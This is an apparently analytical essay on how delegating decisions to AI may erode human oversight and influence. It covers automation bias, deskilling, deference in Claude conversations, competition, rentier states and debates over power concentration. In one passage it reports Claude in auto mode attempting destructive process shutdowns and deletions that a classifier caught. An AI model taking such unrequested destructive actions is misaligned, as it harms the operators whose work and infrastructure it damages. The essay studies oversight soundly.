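| 5% | 13.6% (all testers) | $6.80 | No |
| 5% | 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $2.50 | No |

Once approval is routine, review may not be worth doing even when the system is fairly unreliable. An employer who discovers this can try to restore reviewers' attention, for instance by asking for fewer approvals or planting errors, but Anthropic replaced the reviewer instead.

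### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, including when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave measured something close to it in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer. Some of the 1,372 participants across three experiments could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

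If those two effects were the same however reliable the chatbot was, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Deferring to a system that is right 95% of the time is a good policy on average, so people have little reason to stop.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) emphasises a hopeful finding from the same research that participants were far more likely to override wrong answers when they were rewarded for accuracy and given immediate feedback. Shaw and Nave's own summary is less optimistic, because a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy under those conditions. Immediate feedback is also often unavailable. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a loan was bad, and will probably never learn that a refused applicant would have repaid.

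Experts can also defer to AI when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that citations can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, even though they ought to help people check it.

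Other medical studies seem to disagree widely about how common automation bias is, mostly because they count different things. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples changed a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI advice made pathologists less accurate in only 0.6% of observations. Both figures are shares of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right. In a 2023 study of mammogram readers, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong. The least experienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For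 the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A more accurate AI system gives wrong advice less often, but reviewers may be no better at catching the errors that remain.

Neither training people nor explaining AI output has reliably prevented unchecked approval. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, showing clinicians the reasons for an AI system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias, and people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify. Such work also costs more to check, which makes it even more likely to go unreviewed.

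### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to know how to do the work themselves. EconoTimes cites an August 2026 position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that long use of automation may erode the skills people need to supervise it. The usual evidence for such "deskilling" is a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

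Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. But the study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and how often they were sedated. Although the researchers adjusted for several differences, others may remain. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

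*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested the idea more directly. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. However, some of them performed only a few examinations in that last phase, and the apparent lasting gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

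Given the Norwegian results, experienced doctors seem unlikely to lose as much skill as the Polish study found, although the two studies counted different growths and used different tools. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The case for rapid loss of skill is therefore weak, at least in this field. A more serious worry is that some people may never acquire the skill. Neither study included doctors who had learned with the tool from the start, and even the less experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

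If reviewers' skill does fade, checking can stop being worth its cost even if the AI doesn't improve. At a 5% error rate, a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 30% cuts the value of a check from $30 to $15, which is less than the check costs.

### Advice in real conversations

Outside work, hardly anyone works out whether advice is worth checking. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of excessive deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

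To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 set aside those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three measures:

- Reality distortion: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
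- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by asking for the exact words of a break-up message.

The grades record potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterward. On a test set, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe reality distortion potential, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two measures each reached the severe level in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

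Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some of this potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to say so.

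The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and those in which users had come to believe something false, received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users had already acted on Claude's words or judgements against their own values. People tended to approve of the deference at the time and disapprove once they had noticed what it led to.

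It is unclear whether training on users' ratings therefore teaches AI systems to encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that developers use in training to score answers by how much people would prefer them. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting answers by its scores did not greatly change how common such answers were. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or only the mix of users who left ratings had changed.

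At the December rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Those conversations could affect many people, but this is a problem of individual judgement, and most users were doing something else. The study can't show whether institutions are losing control of their decisions. It also excludes harmless dependence, such as losing the ability to navigate by the stars because of satellite navigation.

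### The companies behind the EconoTimes report

EconoTimes takes its evidence about workplaces from *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), the April report of an MIT working group. The group studied how more than twenty companies, most of them large, were experimenting with generative AI in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing, and interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers. A short version, also called *Humans in the Loop* (MIT, 2026), counts all the companies that joined the interviews and workshops, which were more than fifty.

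The companies mostly used AI to speed up tedious tasks, to predict what experts in other departments would say, or to help newcomers perform like more experienced workers. Where they used it, workers increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out. Some customer service staff now oversee a customer's conversation with a bot. Armstrong and Shah compare this with the machinists who went from operating a mill by hand to watching it run a computer program. They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required.

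This is mainly evidence about who does the work, not how much authority supervisors have. A supervisor may have real authority, as nuclear plant operators generally do, or may spend the day approving generated text. Armstrong and Shah found both kinds of job emerging. The second kind is tedious and resembles the conditions in which Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention.

The report also offers some evidence that delegation is not inevitable. Companies deployed the same technology in very different ways, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have wide discretion over how it changes jobs. But these were early experiments, and companies have more freedom to choose before a rival has shown that one arrangement is much cheaper.

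### Why rivals push each other to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues identify four incentives that could take away much of this discretion. The most direct is competitive pressure. If AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, suppliers and prices, a firm that insists on close human oversight will fall behind. Another is that AI is easier to scale than human labour. Training an accountant takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI accountant for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Investors therefore favour businesses that can grow this way.

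Another incentive comes from gaps in regulation, because employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for their staff, but not for software. This difference in taxes and labour law is real, though Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they describe AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum". The European Union's AI Act was already law when they wrote. Finally, people and firms may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A law firm that expects AI to do junior lawyers' work helps make that true by hiring fewer of them, and ten years later it has fewer senior lawyers who could check the AI.

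A simple game shows how competitive pressure can defeat what both sides want. Two firms sell similar services, and each decides whether to keep people in charge or to delegate to AI. The numbers are invented profits:

| | Rival keeps people | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people** | 10 each | Firm 4, rival 14 |
| **Firm delegates** | Firm 14, rival 4 | 8 each |

If the rival keeps people, a firm earns 14 by delegating and 10 by keeping people. If the rival delegates, it earns 8 by delegating and 4 by keeping people. Delegating earns 4 more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore delegate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept people. Economists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. Earnings could fall this way if, for example, competition passes the savings on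 to customers through lower prices while both firms still have to pay for the AI systems.

A large enough human premium can reverse the result. Suppose customers' willingness to pay for human-run service adds 5 to the profit of any firm that keeps people. Keeping people then earns 15, against 14 from delegating, if the rival keeps people, and 9 against 8 if the rival delegates, so it becomes the dominant strategy. With a premium of 3, the comparisons are 13 against 14 and 7 against 8, and both firms still delegate. The premium has to be more than 4 to make keeping people the dominant strategy. Below that, both firms delegate even though customers prefer people and would pay extra for them. Actual premiums vary widely from one good to another.

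A rule that binds both firms works without any premium. If the law requires both to keep people, each earns 10 instead of 8, so both have reason to support it. A promise alone would not hold, because each firm could gain 4 by breaking it, but a fine of more than 4 would remove that incentive. The rule also has to cover every serious competitor. If a foreign firm can delegate and sell to the same customers, the two firms that obey face the same competitive pressure as before.

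Firms that compete year after year may keep people in charge without a law. Suppose each firm leaves decisions to people as long as the other does, and delegates permanently if the other delegates first. The firm that delegates first then earns 4 more that year and 2 less in every later year. Cooperation can last if each firm values next year's profit at least two-thirds as much as this year's. It becomes much harder with twenty firms, or when outsiders can't tell whether a firm's managers still make the decisions.

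The example depends on both firms being worse off when both delegate. If both firms earned 12 when both delegated, delegating would still be the dominant strategy, but neither firm would want a rule against it. Only outsiders, such as workers or citizens who were losing influence, would have a reason to demand one, and they are not players in this game.

### Strong and weak competition

AI companies are under strong competitive pressure, and they delegate much of their own work to AI. In Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, Claude models screened, graded and summarised the 1.5 million conversations, and people checked only a sample of the grades. Anthropic has also made auto mode the default for all internal use of Claude Code, so its engineers no longer approve each action unless they choose to. In one session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of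 running programs and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that a company may lose output by requiring human approval for every command. Among its business customers, those who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. These users may have been busier programmers to begin with, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more profit. But a software manager who believes that auto mode causes even half of that increase will find it hard to insist on approving every command.

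Across the economy as a whole, the advantage has so far been modest. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's school of public affairs, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which companies put their productivity gain from AI in 2025 at only 1.8%. A firm that held back that year gave up far less than the difference between 10 and 14 in the game. The models of late 2026 can do far more than those of 2025, so the survey doesn't show how long the pressure will stay weak. The Columbia report also finds that many industries have spent money on AI without changing how they operate, particularly where workplaces are heavily regulated or unionised. In such places, a rule or a union contract can serve the same purpose as the binding rule in the game.

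Competition is weaker still where customers cannot easily leave. Residents who dislike how their council writes its budget would have to move house, and courts do not lose cases to cheaper courts nearby. States do compete, most sharply over military decisions, but a council is not threatened by a neighbouring town's faster budget process. A council under financial strain may still drop its reviewers because checking costs more than it appears to save, but no rival will put it out of business if it keeps paying for them.

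## What changes when institutions stop needing people

Handing decisions to AI need not make anyone worse off. If an AI system writes a better budget than the treasurer did, the residents benefit. Delegation will work against people only if the institutions that delegate also lose their reasons for serving them. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people mainly because they cannot work without them, and they trace this implicit alignment through the economy, culture and the state.

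### The economy

A cup of coffee depends on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, hardly any of whom care about the customer. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays her to work. Firms pay wages, workers spend them, and firms earn more by making what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues put workers' pay in the United States at about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a country's yearly output) and consumer spending at about 70%. Even if workers spent all their pay, at least a seventh of consumer spending would have to come from elsewhere, such as pensions, dividends, benefits or borrowing.

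They also describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. Official figures for American businesses, excluding farms and government, look less stable. Workers received 65% of what these businesses produced in the early 1950s and 54.1% in early 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. GDN Online reports that the share was 52.9% by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Weaker unions and globalisation drove much of the decline, which began decades before today's AI. Workers can evidently lose part of their share while firms still need them.

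Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. AI may be able to do those too, and it may also choose the products that shoppers see. Strikes and boycotts would then lose their force, and an industry that many people refuse to work for could use machines instead.

Rising wages would not rule this out. In a simplified model that Kulveit and his co-authors adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do every task.

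Firms need customers, but they may still replace workers until they destroy their own market. In a hypothetical economy of 100 equal firms, each worker earns $50,000 a year and spends $500 of it at every firm. A firm that replaces one worker with a $20,000 AI system saves $30,000 and loses $500 in sales. If all 100 firms do the same, each still saves $30,000 but loses $50,000 in sales. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Falk and Tsoukalas call this a demand externality, a loss of customers that a firm imposes on others and therefore ignores. They propose a tax on automation to make firms take it into account.

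This example assumes that none of the money saved returns to the 100 firms as spending. In practice, the owners of the firms and the AI systems would spend or invest it, perhaps on data centres and power stations instead of groceries. Total demand might hold up even as wage earners' share of it shrank, and firms would then have no commercial reason to regret the change.

In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or government payments, but most economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, machine-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food might become unaffordable even if entertainment were nearly free. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects a long comfortable period first, with trouble only after the machine economy has doubled enough times to run short of some basic resource. Using an acre to house one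 family might then seem selfish, because the sunlight falling on it could power millions of virtual minds.

He concedes that this is one of the vaguer parts of his account. People who own land don't have to sell it, however much a data centre developer offers. They would lose it against their will only if the state taxed it away, seized it or stopped protecting it, so absolute disempowerment in the economy depends heavily on what happens to the state.

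### Culture

The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, required celibacy. They could grow only by recruiting converts and adopting children, and today only a handful remain. Their history is an extreme case of a pattern Kulveit and colleagues see in culture generally. Beliefs, habits and stories compete for people to adopt them and pass them on. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them.

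This limit is loose. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China because a custom can cripple millions of women without destroying the society that practises it. People also steer culture deliberately, by teaching, criticising and censoring, and these efforts have probably protected them at least as much as the slow failure of harmful customs has.

AI systems can now write stories and songs and choose which ones reach people, and they increasingly read what other AI systems write. An idea that spreads this way would no longer need a healthy human community to survive. AI systems could also test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory or an addictive game before people learned to be suspicious of the first one.

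The paper's main example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through the public record. But it spread because people found it fascinating, so human taste still determined what was passed on.

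Ideas that drive away a chatbot's paying customers cut off the money for its servers, unless that money comes from businesses that no longer depend on human customers. The cultural argument therefore depends on the economic one being right.

Kulveit and his co-authors illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in that position, lively but with little effect on what most of the world's minds produce. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand the culture around them, or they become instruments in disputes between networks of machines. An ideology hostile to humans could then last, because it would not need humans to maintain it.

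### The state

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was resisting their coup. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that European states became more responsive to their populations partly because the states relied on them for taxes and soldiers.

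Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies.

Being needed gives people leverage over an institution only if they are able to refuse. Plantation owners in the American South depended entirely on the people they enslaved, and used violence to stop them from withholding their work. Need is also not the only reason institutions support people. Modern states support many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Pensioners vote, and nearly everyone has elderly relatives or expects to grow old.

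These examples weaken the claim that states serve people mainly because they need them, but they don't refute it. Pensioners have always lived in states that depended on their children's work, and nobody has seen how a state treats its people when almost all of them are in the pensioners' position.

AI could replace people in each of the roles that give them leverage over the state. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace police officers and soldiers who might disobey. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, which officials now apply with some discretion and sometimes mercy.

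Duvenaud also expects governments to become less tolerant of protest. Most people now have jobs and cannot block roads all day. He thinks a state that allowed today's freedoms would collapse if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time. Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, since people would be losing political power just as they became more able to cause trouble. Duvenaud answered that this was why governments would crack down. His forecast assumes that idle people would mostly protest, and that governments would find repression easier than paying them enough to stay content.

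Relative disempowerment might look like good government. Crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to write the laws and explain what they mean, and everything keeps running during a general strike. In absolute disempowerment, the state mainly protects itself. Citizens live under laws they cannot follow without AI, and officials treat human involvement as a security risk.

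### What oil states show

Every state so far has needed its people, but some have depended less on taxing them. A rentier state relies largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, that few of its citizens help to produce. It can keep taxes low and still pay for patronage and police. Scholars summed up the idea by reversing the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation", as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

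Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured how well its oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A state that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s scored about 1.5 points lower as a result.

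The estimated harm was much greater in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery that brought in $10 billion a year lowered the score by an estimated 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Exports of food and other crops showed no such harm. This fits the argument about AI, because farming employs many people and oil production employs few. But crop revenue also goes mostly to private sellers, while oil revenue goes largely to governments, so the comparison cannot show whether the harm comes from employing few workers or from easy revenue.

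Ross also tested whether oil matters because it lets governments rely less on taxes. When he controlled for governments' reliance on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%, which suggests that taxes explain only a modest part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years.

A more basic weakness of Ross's method is that a handful of control variables cannot capture every difference besides oil between countries like Kuwait and Denmark. A fixed-effects model deals with lasting differences by comparing each country with itself in other years. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used one.

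Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge on this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They assembled data from as far back as 1800 and followed countries as their reliance on natural resources grew. Growing reliance was not associated with authoritarianism, and many of their models suggested that resources had helped democracy.

Both sides may be right about different periods. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data but let the effect of oil change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted as producers only countries with at least $500 of oil per person a year. They found this pattern even with fixed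 effects. They argue that oil began to protect autocrats only after governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms in the 1970s, because a few Western companies had kept most of the profits until then.

Smith and Waldner are not convinced that this is a general rule. They find that since the early 1980s oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and results have been mixed in Africa and Southeast Asia. They argue that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies survive.

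The safest conclusion is that oil money has helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, most clearly around the Persian Gulf. This is much narrower than the claim that governments turn on citizens whose taxes they no longer need. Ross himself noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the comparison to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any work a person can. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and a technology company provides free meals because engineers could leave for a rival. If AGI does the work,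 those investments no longer pay. Laine had made a similar case in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, and later added a note explaining that he was more worried about humanity's collective position than about inequality between people, which some readers had taken to be the main concern.

Drago and Laine also grant that most parents would want a human teacher, but they reply to those who think people will insist on one that nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the school. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on the human premium, since people can pay extra for human service only if they have an income. It is less of a problem for public schools in a democracy, where parents can vote for the funding even if it earns the state nothing.

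Drago and Laine's own evidence shows how differently rulers can behave with similar incentives. Citing the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, they compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers who face a credible one build welfare states to prevent it. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last, because a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

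Some writers overstate the comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is false for Oman and Saudi Arabia, where citizens have little say in how the state is run but live far better than their grandparents did. Their situation is much closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more cautious. He treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks that abundance and unprecedented freedom are also possible.

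AI could weaken people's position more than oil has. An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the soldiers and clerks, and a ruler who relied on it would not have to prepare for it to run out.

But most governments would find AI profits harder to collect than oil profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain in which the lasting profits from automation go abroad as licence fees for AI. Companies deduct these fees before paying corporate tax, so the tax collects almost nothing. The government would need a levy on AI revenue or on the fees leaving the country. Without one, it would resemble the oil producers of the 1950s, whose wealth went to foreign companies. It would be short of money and still need its residents' taxes. The rentier comparison fits best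 where a government can tax large AI companies directly, as the United States and China could.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) argues that taxes on labour are in little danger. The think tank, which opposes taxes on AI use, calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 21% over a decade for the tax base to keep weakening, and it considers that unrealistic. But this calculation is about total revenue, and citizens' leverage depends on who supplies it. Workers could supply a smaller share each year even as the total rose.

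Norway is the best evidence that a state can receive large sums from outside the labour market and still serve its people. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives established democracies some reason for confidence, but Norway has continued to depend on its citizens' work.

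### When a remedy in one system weakens another

The economy, culture and the state can correct one another. Governments regulate companies, for instance, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this correction isn't guaranteed, because the same kind of influence can serve any interest, as the tobacco industry's political power showed.

The connections behind that objection can also spread repairs. Public disgust with an industry can deprive it of recruits, as long as it still needs any, and voters who are losing their wages can still elect a government that taxes the people who are gaining. To show that the damage will outweigh the repairs, Kulveit and his co-authors must also claim that AI weakens all three systems at once. They point out that AI companies already resist some regulation, that governments compete to develop AI, and that some people want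 to remove the stigma from romantic relationships with it.

Redistributing income from AI can protect people's living standards but weaken their leverage over the government. Suppose ten million people each earn $40,000 a year and pay $10,000 of it in tax. If a million of them stop working for a year, the government loses $10 billion. Now suppose AI takes all their jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay each person $30,000 a year. Everyone has as much to spend as before. But if a million people refuse to cooperate, the government loses no revenue, and it can save $30 billion by cutting off their payments for a year. People now rely for their income on a government that doesn't need their taxes. Kulveit and his co-authors call this a shifted burden, because the task of keeping the economy aligned with people now falls on the state.

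Taxes on AI create the same difficulty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. But a successful token tax would itself give a government income that did not come from its citizens' work. Acting early helps only if citizens also use their remaining leverage to secure rights over the money, for instance through payments that a government cannot easily cut or their own shares in AI companies.

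Duvenaud expects dependence on a basic income to make politics harsher. He told Wiblin that when people create their own wealth, a neighbour's success takes nothing from them. He compared people living on a fixed pool of public money to baby birds competing for the same food. Each group would have a reason to argue that other ways of life deserved less. He acknowledged that people might instead campaign together for a larger pool.

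Alaska is a small-scale example of a state that pays its residents instead of taxing their incomes. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. Two years later voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore it, and politicians still fight over its size. Alaskans could defend their payments through elections even though they paid no state income tax. But most of them had jobs, the dividend was a small part of their income, and federal law protected their right to vote.

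Remedies for culture and the state have similar drawbacks. A government that restricts manipulative AI content gains power over what citizens read and hear, including criticism of the government. Giving voters more direct control over the state would restrain officials but also make the state more vulnerable to the people or AI systems that shape voters' opinions.

Economists have begun to study how governments could raise money in such a world. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the main burden of taxation to move away from labour. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they also consider a later stage in which autonomous AGI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Taxing human consumption might then raise too little, so they ask how heavily to tax the AGI systems. They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding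 how many fish to take from a growing stock, because a heavy tax now leaves less to grow and to tax later. The best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. Their calculation assumes that people can still set the rate and collect the tax.

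## Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

Where oil money has helped autocrats stay in power, their subjects lost influence but the autocrats kept theirs. An economy that runs on AI would presumably have owners and rulers too. Several researchers accept that most people could lose their leverage, but doubt that these owners and rulers would also lose control. They expect power to become concentrated instead.

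The two outcomes may feel much the same to someone with no shares and no public office, but they call for different remedies. Voters and courts can try to restrain a small group of powerful people, but they have no such group to restrain if nobody is in control.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that power is more likely to concentrate in a few people than to be lost by everyone. He can imagine everyone losing power even after engineers have solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He wrote the post as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper, and the figure is his judgement rather than a calculation.

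Power could also become concentrated suddenly. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could defeat all opposition, even if the AI is aligned. Its example is the head of a Pentagon research programme who decides to seize power. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is a slower route to a similar result, in which markets, culture and politics take power from most people without anyone plotting it, while a small elite keeps its power.

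### Owners, customers and leaders

If machines do all the work, wages disappear. Davidson argues that the money firms used to pay in wages then goes to the owners of the machines, who are people. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. AI then replaces every worker and doubles output, so the owners receive $200. People as a group still receive everything the economy produces, although anyone who lived on wages alone now receives nothing.

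The result could be different if AI systems earned wages and owned property. Davidson thinks their wages might fall to little more than the cost of running the systems, because anyone could add AI workers by buying more computing power. Governments could also tax those wages heavily. Davidson doesn't see why competition would force people to give AI systems property, since an owner can let an AI system invest unsupervised and still keep the profits.

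Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may produce most stories and ideas, but people with money will choose which ones to buy. A creed that called for human extinction might no longer ruin the communities that produced it, but few people would buy it. He admits that products such as TikTok already exploit people's weaknesses, but he expects the people these products harm to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are doing well.

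His argument about the state depends on how few people would have to act. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies might number only in the dozens. Their AI advisers, if truthful, can warn them that they are about to lose control. These leaders also deal with one another repeatedly, so they could sustain cooperation the way two firms that compete year after year can.

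Davidson adds that a gradual loss leaves time to understand and respond to the problem with AI's help. This assumes that people can still act once they understand. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that asking an aligned AI system for a solution could work, though he would not want it to be the main plan. He worries that people will first do something they cannot undo, such as making extremely capable systems available to everyone.

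### Keeping wealth and keeping control

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied to Davidson in the comments, starting with the meaning of "aligned". If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the danger depends on misalignment. But he uses a weaker and more common sense, in which AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks people could still lose power to AI that was aligned in this sense. Davidson disagreed about more than the definition, answering that even this weaker alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

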